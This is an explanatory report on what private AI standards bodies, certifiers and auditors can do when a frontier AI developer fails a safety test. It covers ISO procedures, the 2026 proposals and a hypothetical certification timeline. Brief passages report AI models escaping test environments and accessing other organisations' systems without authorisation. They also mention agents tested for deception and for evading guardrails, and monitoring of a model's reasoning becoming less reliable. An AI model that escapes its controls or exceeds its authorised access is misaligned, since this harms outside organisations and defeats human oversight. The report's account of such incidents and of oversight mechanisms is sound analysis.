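# What private AI standards organisations can do when a developer fails a test

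## Which private bodies set standards for AI, and what counts as failing a test?

Private AI standards organisations are non-governmental bodies that write AI safety requirements, test models, or certify developers. Industry, philanthropy or paying clients fund them, and most have no legal power over the companies they assess. During 2026 they became central to American policy on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In July the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to review these models before release. By September three leading developers were planning a body of their own, and at the end of that month six companies signed a White House accord that relies on auditors the companies hire themselves.

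Under all of these arrangements, an outside tester cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that fails a test. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can give a beginner working help with a biological weapon. The developer, the company that trained the model, still owns it and still decides whether to release it, which means making it available outside the company through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the files of numbers that a model consists of). The tester can tell the developer, and depending on its contract it may also be free to tell the public. If it has issued a certificate, it can withdraw it. For the finding to have any further effect on the developer, someone other than the tester has to act on it. This could be a customer who will not buy without the certificate, an insurer who raises the premium, a government, or the developer itself, keeping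 an earlier promise.

### Five roles

Standards bodies, auditors and watchdogs do different jobs, although journalists use the terms almost interchangeably. What an organisation can withhold from a developer that fails a test depends on which job it does.

A standards body writes the requirements. The best-known example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so it has no certificate to withdraw from a company that ignores the standard.

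An evaluator tests a model, or examines a developer's safety practices, and reports what it finds. METR, a Californian non-profit, does this for frontier models, focusing on how much they can do without human help. An evaluator's only leverage is its findings, and to test a model before release it usually needs the developer to grant access, which weakens its position in a dispute.

A certifier attests that a developer or product meets a standard, and can suspend or withdraw the attestation. Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessment firm, sells this kind of accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), responded to the White House accord by asking who audits the AI auditors. Accreditors already check and approve certifiers that issue certificates under ISO standards. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board does this, and has accredited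 firms including Schellman.

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its own members and discipline them, with or without government backing. AI does not yet have a working one. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is funded by industry, but it works on shared research and good practice, not discipline. The nearest example, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still a plan.

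One organisation can hold several of these roles, and news reports sometimes use different terms for them. The planned Authority would reportedly "certify" outside auditors, which is accreditation in the terms above. The external auditor in the White House accord is an evaluator because it reports on whether a company's controls work, and the company has no certificate to lose if the report is bad.

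### Four results that people call a failed test

"The model failed its safety test" can describe at least four different findings, with quite different implications for release.

The failure that sounds most alarming in a headline is a dangerous capability, which means the model can do something harmful, such as break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through producing a pathogen. Testers often switch off the model's refusals for these evaluations to find out the most it could do. A high score is a bad result, even though the model has not malfunctioned. Most large developers have a published safety framework that sets out which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. They usually respond by adding protections such as monitoring, restricted access and better security around the weights. A dangerous capability is therefore a reason to delay release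 until those protections are in place. Protections are harder to maintain for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who has the files can remove them and the developer cannot recall the files.

Testers may also find that a safeguard fails, either because an attacker talks the model out of its refusals or because the model itself gets past a control meant to contain it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also reports that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If a model has no dangerous knowledge, a filter that users can evade is a minor problem that the developer can patch after launch,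 but the same flaw in a model that has already shown a dangerous capability is the strongest technical reason to stop.

A different kind of finding is that a management process is missing. The auditor examines whether the company has made somebody responsible for each risk, whether staff know how to report an incident, and whether anyone checks that the monitoring runs. If the company has not met a requirement of the standard, a certifier records a nonconformity and normally gives the company time to correct it. Such a finding is very little evidence about any particular model. A company with perfect paperwork can still train a dangerous model, and a gap in an incident log does not mean that the company's next release will be harmful. People who work with management standards would not treat a single nonconformity as an instruction to halt a release.

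Finally, a developer may have broken a promise in its own safety framework. An outsider may be able to establish this without access to the model, using only the framework and a record of what the company did. The significance of the breach depends on the wording of the promise. If the company promised to publish a risk report by a certain date and was three weeks late, the breach has no bearing on whether the model is safe to use. If it promised not to release a model above some threshold without specified protections, and those protections are absent, its own rule forbids the release. A broken promise is the only finding for which a written instruction to stop may already exist, although the developer wrote that instruction and can usually change it.

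Two situations therefore imply that a release should stop. In one, a model has a dangerous capability and no working safeguard against it. In the other, the developer has broken a promise that made safeguards a condition of release. Any body that intends to act on failed tests has to decide which findings count as failures, and the 2026 proposals are vaguest on this point.

### The Hassabis proposal

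On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a new American body to assess frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices brokers in the United States under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA. The federal government would oversee the proposed body, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to compete for technical talent and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing.

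The body would maintain a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above its thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. The developer of such a model would be called a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first share models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security, covering cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. It would also test AI agents for deception and attempts to get around guardrails. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", it could quickly be formalised, and frontier models would then have to pass it to be deployed in the US market.

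In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, a lab could release a model immediately after a bad review. In the later stage, the lab could not release that model in the United States at all. Hassabis does not explain who would make passing a condition of release, which would presumably take a statute or a regulator acting under one. The essay names no fine, expulsion or other penalty for a lab that declines to share its model. The review period of "up to 30 days" also has no minimum, so a lab that shared its model three days before launch would still comply.

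The only inducement Hassabis mentions is the prestige of being called a Frontier Lab. Oddly, a company earns that title by building a model that scores high enough on the benchmarks, and title-holders would only "be encouraged" to adopt good conduct. As the essay is written, a lab whose model did badly in the safety review would keep the title.

The proposal also doesn't define a pass mark. Its assessment mixes tests of dangerous capability with tests of behaviour and checks on practices such as watermarking AI-generated images. If a high score on biological threats were enough to fail a model, every sufficiently capable model would fail, however well its developer had protected it. If safeguards count, someone at the body has to judge how much protection is enough, because a benchmark doesn't determine that. The labs would also help design the tests at first. Hassabis recognises the risk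 that developers will tune their models to questions they already know, and he wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret.

News reports made the plan sound stronger than it is. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presented it under a headline about a referee with "the power to hit pause". The essay says the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, up to "coordinating a slowdown" among the Frontier Labs. Coordination depends on labs being willing to slow down, and the essay gives the body no means of dealing with one that is not.

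In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described his talks with the Trump administration as very positive and said the other leading labs agreed with him at a high level. He hoped to see the watchdog working before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the idea was building, but asked whether it was a good one.

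### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed forming a joint standards body. Their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

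Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a fuller account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The three companies intended to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to follow-up reports collected in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The plan again took FINRA as its template. Nobody had set out any enforcement powers, and by early December there was still no public report of them or of a launch.

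The original plan included federal oversight, but Stan reports that this was dropped when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This loss matters more than the change of name because Hassabis's design relied on the government to make the voluntary review compulsory. A purely private Authority can start with voluntary reviews, but the reports describe no way for it to make them compulsory.

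None of the three tasks would by itself let the Authority penalise a developer, even one with a damning report from a certified auditor. A testing standard would define failure, so that two evaluators of the same model would be more likely to agree. The Authority would learn about failures after release from incident reports, if members sent them in. The only thing it could take away is an auditor's certification, which would penalise the auditor. To penalise developers, the founders would have to write penalties into the membership rules and give members a reason to stay when a penalty fell due. FINRA has less trouble keeping its members, because a broker that leaves generally cannot go on trading with the public.

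### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the Authority, President Trump and six company leaders signed a short document at the White House, known as both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

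The accord creates no organisation to test models. It describes four layers of control inside and around each company, which Mascellino sets out in order:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining unintended access
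- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of everyone above and makes sure the company deals with the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

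Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters the commitments were voluntary. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the large developers.

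Connor Martin formerly negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he reads the accord as he would have read one of those agreements. In its central sentence, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin argues that a government lawyer would strike both words because no conduct could ever prove them false. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies commit to holding their meetings. Martin considers the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, and he finds nothing in it that legally binds anyone.

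Trump said in September that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people. The administration has since formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The commitments became more definite on 3 December, when the White House published dates that the companies had accepted after meeting with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

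Setting dates is better than saying what companies "should" do, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will find that awkward to explain. The order of the dates is odd, though, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards are also internal, so an auditor who starts promptly will have a roadmap to read but little to measure the company against. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

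The accord also has no rule about what follows a bad audit. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model misusing its network access, the four layers send the report to the board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes the fault. But the accord does not make a clean audit a condition of release, so the company may launch its next model before the fault is fixed. None of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to anyone outside the company. The accord also does not specify who may serve as an auditor or what method they should use. Of the four kinds of failure, it mainly addresses those involving controls and processes. A missing process is the weakest reason to stop a release, and even when the finding is a dangerous capability, the accord leaves the decision to the company that made the model.

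### Reasons for a private body, and objections

Supporters' strongest argument is speed. Hassabis wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter, with old ones retired once models score too high for the results to be useful, and federal rule-making seldom moves that fast. Another argument is expertise. People who know how to test a frontier model are scarce and expensive, and an industry-funded body can pay them, but that funding also makes it depend on the companies it judges.

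Supporters can also claim that a private body has some political independence, since it does not have to change course with each administration. The events of 2026 only partly support this. Hassabis asked for federal oversight, and so, at first, did the three companies. They settled on a body free of government when the executive order stalled, so independence looks more like a fallback than a principle. Still, those events show that a private body can get started while the government is undecided, which is a limited advantage. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) similarly welcomed the White House accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but found that it left other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

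Another reason Trump gave was that the companies have enough at stake to restrain themselves and one another. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he told reporters, according to Scribner and colleagues. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations disputes this. A company that spends money, staff and computing power on safety has less left for making its model more capable, and capability is what customers have paid for so far. A company will shift those resources to safety when safety failures cost it more than racing ahead earns, and the accord changes neither amount. Martin's argument seems stronger. A disaster would hurt the company responsible, but the company has to weigh that uncertain loss against the revenue it would lose now by delaying.

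Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the day the agency opened, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary review. Both accept that some releases should not happen, but they disagree about whether the power to prevent them should exist before the tests have been shown to work or only afterwards. Anthropic has since joined the plan for a private Authority. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Amodei said at the White House in September that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

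Others object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that it was not enough for AI. At about the same time, Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the labs' self-policing at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Stan's brief summary reports both statements but gives no detailed alternative from either man.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the Authority, the joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. About two weeks later, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord and explained its internal risk reviews and external auditors to the press. The two positions can be reconciled because under the accord each company chooses its own auditor and answers to its own board, while the Authority would write the tests for every member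 and decide which auditors qualify.

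## What can a certifier do when a developer fails?

The heaviest penalty a certifier can impose is withdrawing its certificate. It usually does this slowly, after giving the developer several chances to fix the problem, and the developer can keep releasing models throughout.

Three international standards shape the procedure for AI. The developer has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which covers its "AI management system", meaning the policies and checks behind its AI work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out how certifiers should audit management systems of every kind, including those for quality and information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. NABCB, India's accreditor, reproduces the clauses of the last two standards side by side in its checklist for approving certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation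 Review Report* (2026).

### From a finding to a decision

A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study how the developer has designed its system, and in stage 2 they check whether staff follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

Auditors can record a nonconformity at any of these audits, but they have to tie it to a specific requirement and set out their evidence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one as one that does not. An auditor would probably call it minor if a manager forgot to sign one risk assessment, but it would be major if nobody had assessed the risks of the last three models. Several minor findings against the same requirement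 can add up to a major one.

The auditors present their findings at a closing meeting and agree a deadline with the developer. The developer has to understand a finding but need not accept it, and the auditors pass any unresolved disagreement to the certifier. The developer then works out the cause of the fault and proposes a correction to repair it and a corrective action to stop it from recurring. The auditors must not suggest either remedy, because the certifier would then be judging its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management.

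The certifier can accept a plan for fixing a minor nonconformity, but for a major one it must verify, from documents or through a further audit, that the developer has carried out the correction and corrective action. People who did not conduct the audit then decide about the certificate.

An applicant with an unresolved major nonconformity gets no certificate. If the certifier cannot verify the fix within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage before it can recommend certification. A developer that already has a certificate ordinarily keeps it while working on the problem. At recertification, though, the certifier cannot extend the certificate past its expiry date if a major nonconformity is still open.

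A certifier must suspend a certificate when the client's management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements, when the client refuses audits at the required frequency, or when the client asks for suspension. *Understanding the status of your certification*, by the British certification company BSI, repeats these grounds almost word for word. If the failure affects only part of what the certificate covers, the certifier can narrow its scope. For example, a developer whose certificate covers a chatbot and a coding agent might lose certification for only the coding agent, and would then have to change its advertising to match.

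A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. The certifier has to restore it if the developer resolves the problem, and withdraw it or narrow its scope if the developer misses the certifier's deadline. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, most suspensions are expected to last no more than six months. TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2024) gives clients six months to provide evidence that they have completed the required actions.

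ISO/IEC 42006 sets stricter qualifications for auditors but does not strengthen the sanctions. An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. The certifier must also ask in advance whether the developer will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and cannot proceed if the missing material would prevent an adequate audit. But the added clauses in the checklist contain no AI-specific ground for suspension and no shorter deadline for a dangerous model.

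ISO/IEC 17021-1 does cover what happens when an auditor discovers an immediate and significant risk, such as a safety risk, during an audit. The lead auditor reports it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier, which may change the audit plan or end the audit. The clause does not require anyone to warn customers or the authorities, and the certifier's confidentiality rules generally forbid it to disclose client information without consent unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. An auditor who found the biological-weapons result described earlier could therefore use this procedure to stop the audit, but would have no procedure for stopping the release.

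### Appeals and public registers

A developer can appeal against a refusal, suspension or withdrawal. The certifier hears the appeal itself, using people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision, and it must not retaliate against the developer for appealing. The Norwegian certification company DNV normally allows 21 days to lodge an appeal, under its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, and its appeals clauses do not specify whether a suspension stays in force until the decision.

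The public learns much less than the developer. A certifier must disclose a certificate's status to anyone who asks, although a client can have some information restricted in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. The certifier may publish the status without being asked, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't require that. The audit report and the nonconformities in it stay confidential. DNV tells suspended clients that both they and DNV must inform all enquirers of the suspension, which helps only customers who ask.

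Many certifiers also keep an online directory, but it may not show suspensions. According to a drafting comment left in a BSI policy, BSI's client directory shows only active certificates. A customer who searched there for a suspended company would find nothing, and could not tell whether the company had failed an audit, let its certificate expire or never held one.

Accreditors can be more open about certifiers than certifiers are about their clients. ANAB, the American accreditor, publishes a list of the management-system certifiers it has suspended, with the standard, the dates and a brief reason. It shows, for instance, that SGS's accreditation for an aerospace quality standard was suspended from 30 August to 21 November 2024, with the reason given as "Voluntary". Customers would learn far more from a similar public list of suspended AI developers, with the start date and reason for each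 suspension, than from a directory that removes developers that fail.

### A hypothetical case, January to September 2027

Suppose a developer has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a year. Its own procedure requires a risk assessment before every release, but a surveillance audit finds that staff skipped it for the last two models. The auditors grade this as a major nonconformity.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets the certifier set the deadlines for correction. The deadlines in this example come from the aerospace audits of PJR, an American certifier, which requires an acceptable plan by day 30 and evidence of correction by day 60. The appeal and suspension periods are the 21 days and six months described above. The release dates are spaced like those of three real models: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

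| Date in 2027 | What happens to the certificate | What the developer releases | What a customer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The audit ends with a major nonconformity; the certificate stays valid | | Nothing about the finding |
| 4 February | | Model A | Nothing about the finding |
| 10 February | The developer submits its plan | | Nothing about the finding |
| 12 March | Evidence falls due, and the certifier finds that staff are still skipping assessments | | Nothing about the finding |
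| 24 March | The suspension letter arrives; the certificate is invalid | | The suspension, if the customer asks or notices a missing directory entry |
| 14 April | The time for an appeal runs out | | The same |
| 20 April | | Model B replaces A | The same |
| 9 August | | Model C replaces B | The same |
| 24 September | The certifier withdraws the certificate | | The withdrawal, if the customer asks |

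The process takes 256 days. Customers can learn nothing about the failure for the first 72 days, and by the time of the withdrawal the developer has released and replaced two generations of the model. The release of model A on 4 February is the most awkward step, because customers could buy it from a company that had a valid certificate and an open finding for skipping risk assessments.

A certifier could suspend the certificate soon after the audit, without waiting for the 60 days, if it judged the failure serious enough. If the developer instead repaired its procedure by March, the certificate would never lapse and most customers would never hear of the nonconformity. The procedure is meant to end this way, which is reasonable for a paperwork fault, but it means that a valid certificate doesn't show whether a company had a clean audit or is correcting a major failure.

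Some contracts let a certifier act more quickly. UL Solutions, an American safety company, certifies AI management systems under its *Service Terms* (July 2026). These require a client to report any change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, parameters and training data, and to do so before deploying a material change. UL then decides whether the change calls for another assessment or a suspension. If the client fails to report as required, or if UL finds that the change has created a nonconformity, the certificate "will no longer be valid". This is closer to a pre-release check than anything in ISO/IEC 17021-1. However, UL still has to find out about unreported changes, and a developer that loses its certificate can keep its model on the market.

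### Why the certificate is weak evidence about a model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks but lets it set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. If staff measured a dangerous capability, recorded it, and followed the organisation's procedure for accepting the risk, auditors might find no nonconformity. Auditors also work from a sample of records and interviews, and they cover only the scope stated on the certificate, which may leave out some of the organisation's products.

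Certifiers' contracts limit certification to the developer's management system. UL's terms exclude "any safety certification" other than certification of the management system. Under those terms, the certificate is not an approval or guarantee of any specific AI system. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Even with a valid certificate, a developer would be breaking the rules if it put the certifier's mark on a model's download page in a way that suggested the model had passed.

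A management audit could address a release in one way. Under ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of the stage 2 audit is to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures. If a developer has written its safety framework into its management system, an auditor could record a breach of the framework, such as a release without the promised protections, as a nonconformity. The audit would probably come after the release, but this is still the strongest reason to want frontier developers to hold the certificate.

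Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In the more demanding version, called Type 2, the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The report lists each test and any exceptions, such as two former employees whose accounts stayed open too long. The firm also gives an opinion, which can be clean despite minor exceptions, but it can qualify that opinion if the exceptions are serious enough.

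No one suspends a SOC 2 report, because it records what the accountants found in a past period and gives the supplier no continuing status. If the report lists failures, called exceptions, the supplier can still give it to customers, usually in confidence, and explain what it has fixed. Customers can then decide whether the exceptions matter for their own use. Losing an ISO certificate is a clearer signal, but it gives customers much less information, because they may never learn why the supplier lost it. A detailed report with exceptions would be more useful for judging one model, if it covered tests of that model and the developer had to show it to someone.

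### AIUC-1 and the repeated test

AIUC-1 is meant to tie certification more closely to how a system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that links the standard to insurance, wrote it for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or issuing refunds. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess an agent's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical evaluations and issues the certificate.

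The requirements cover matters such as limiting an agent's access to data, preventing it from acting beyond its authority, logging what it does, and planning for failures. At least every three months, outside experts have to test for:

- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- further high-risk outputs that the company has defined
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the system presents as fact
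- tool calls that exceed the agent's authority or reach restricted information

The standard also calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly, in which testers try to get the agent to ignore its safeguards or covertly give it hostile instructions. The requirement on catastrophic misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is looser. The company has to "implement or document guardrails", but there is no separate quarterly test, so AIUC-1 is strictest on the risks of ordinary business deployment and much less strict on the frontier-model risks that most worry governments.

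It is unclear how failing a retest affects a company's certificate. Under the July 2026 requirements, companies must record test results, make repairs and track follow-up work, but there is no pass mark and no rule for suspending or withdrawing the certificate after a failure. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, explains that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the quarterly tests are necessary to keep it valid. Skipping a test would therefore put the certificate at risk, but taking it and doing badly might not.

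A certifier would most likely give the developer time to repair the fault. Initial certification already works this way. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says testing identifies vulnerabilities and the client fixes them before the final audit. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If so, an agent could fail a retest nine months after certification and its certificate would not show the failure.

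AIUC also works more closely with its clients than an ISO certifier is allowed to. According to Schellman, which audits against the standard, AIUC's team starts by working with the client to assess gaps in its policies and safeguards. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may review a client before the audit only to settle the scope and judge whether the client is ready. AIUC's early help probably makes agents safer, but it also gives AIUC a stake in the client's success before the first official test. Such ties may discourage certifiers from punishing the companies that pay them, which is a wider problem in certification.

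Even a strict AIUC-1 retest would not show whether a frontier model is safe to release, because the standard assesses an agent with particular instructions, tools and permissions. Showing that a refund agent is well contained provides no evidence about what the same model would do for someone who reached it through an API and wanted help with a weapon. AIUC itself argues the converse, that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is properly controlled.

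### If the developer keeps displaying the mark

A developer that loses its certificate may leave the logo on its website, through neglect or on purpose. The certifier's first remedy is its contract with the developer. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires an enforceable agreement that forbids clients from making misleading statements about their certification and requires them to stop using advertising that mentions the certification after it is withdrawn. UL's agreement requires clients to "immediately cease" all claims about an invalid certificate.

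The standard lists the steps a certifier can take against misuse: a request for correction, suspension, withdrawal, publication of the offence and legal action. Once the certifier has withdrawn the certificate, only publication and legal action are likely to have much effect. A court can order the company to stop making the false claim. Damages would be harder to win, because the certifier would have to prove what the claim had cost it.

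American trademark law offers a second remedy. A certification mark is a sign that its owner lets others use to show that their goods or services meet the owner's standards. The owner of a registered mark can sue a company that uses it without permission, seeking an injunction and in some cases the company's profits. The owner also has a reason to sue, since it can lose the registration if it fails to control how others use the mark. This remedy works best against a copied logo. If a developer only writes that it is "ISO 42001 certified", it may not be using the certifier's mark, and the dispute is then about false advertising. Competitors can also sue for false advertising if the claim has hurt their business.

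Consumer-protection law applies regardless of who owns the mark. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business claims, such as a false claim to hold a certificate. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from displaying a quality mark to consumers without the necessary authorisation, even if no one can show that the mark misled them.

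The FTC brought a case over such a claim against RagingWire Data Centers. RagingWire had certified that it followed Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, run by the US Department of Commerce. The FTC alleged in 2019 that the company let this certification lapse in January 2018 but kept advertising it until October, despite a warning from the department. RagingWire removed the claims after the FTC contacted it. The false claim had stayed up for about nine months, longer than the entire hypothetical case above. The company settled in 2020, accepting an order not to misrepresent its participation in privacy or security programmes, including those run by self-regulatory or standard-setting organisations. It paid no fine, though breaching the order could have led to civil penalties.

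## Can a developer release the model anyway?

A developer can release the model anyway unless a law or a contract forbids it. Neither a bad test result nor the loss of a certificate has legal force of its own. As of December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to pass an outside safety test before releasing a frontier model, and no developer has publicly signed a contract that does. The European Union comes closest to an exception, because the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release one.

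### A promise to the standards body

When a developer joins a body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it could sign a contract promising not to release any model that fails the body's tests. The reports on the Authority describe no such promise, and the White House accord is voluntary. A court could also enforce such a promise only if its terms were much more exact than the 2026 proposals.

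The contract would first need to state clearly when a developer must withhold a model. A clause such as "A member will not release an unsafe model" is close to useless, because after a failed test the parties will disagree about whether the model is unsafe. A workable clause would name the test, the score that counts as failure and the safeguards that would then allow release. For example, it might forbid release of a model that helps novices through more than a set share of a laboratory procedure, until testers have tried for 200 hours to get past its refusals and failed. A judge could tell whether the developer had met these conditions, even if people disagreed about the numbers. The clause would also have to define "release", because otherwise the developer could sell the model to twenty large customers and claim the sale was only a pilot.

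The contract should name the person or panel that decides whether the model has failed, set a deadline for that decision and specify whether the hold continues during an appeal. If the developer makes the decision, the contract adds little to the developer's own safety framework.

The hardest part of enforcing the contract is getting a useful remedy. Courts normally compensate for a broken contract with damages, and a standards body loses little or no money when a member releases a model early. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one that works as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. The body would rather have an injunction, a court order not to release the model. Judges grant injunctions only where money would be inadequate, and they also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A clause in which the member accepts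 that damages are inadequate would help, but it wouldn't bind the judge. The body could also take a large deposit that the member forfeits if it releases a model during a hold, although the member might sue to recover the deposit as an unlawful penalty.

Even a well-drafted promise to hold a release may end when the developer leaves the organisation. Californian non-profit law, for example, lets a member resign at any time, though the member keeps any obligations it has already taken on by contract. If the duty to hold a release exists only in the rules for current members, a developer with a bad result could resign and release the model immediately. The drafters could prevent this by attaching the duty to each model when the developer submits it and stating that the duty survives resignation. Developers might then refuse to join, or might submit fewer models. Competitors who agree together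 to hold back products also have to consider antitrust law.

### The developer's own safety framework

A developer can usually change its own safety framework, and some frameworks state when the developer may relax them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes commercial sense, but one careless competitor could lead other developers with similar clauses to relax their requirements too.

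The company also makes most of the judgements the rule depends on. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) gives two examples from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published safety report. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That was the cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a much less capable model. OpenAI also found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring ability. Both decisions may be defensible, but OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree to them.

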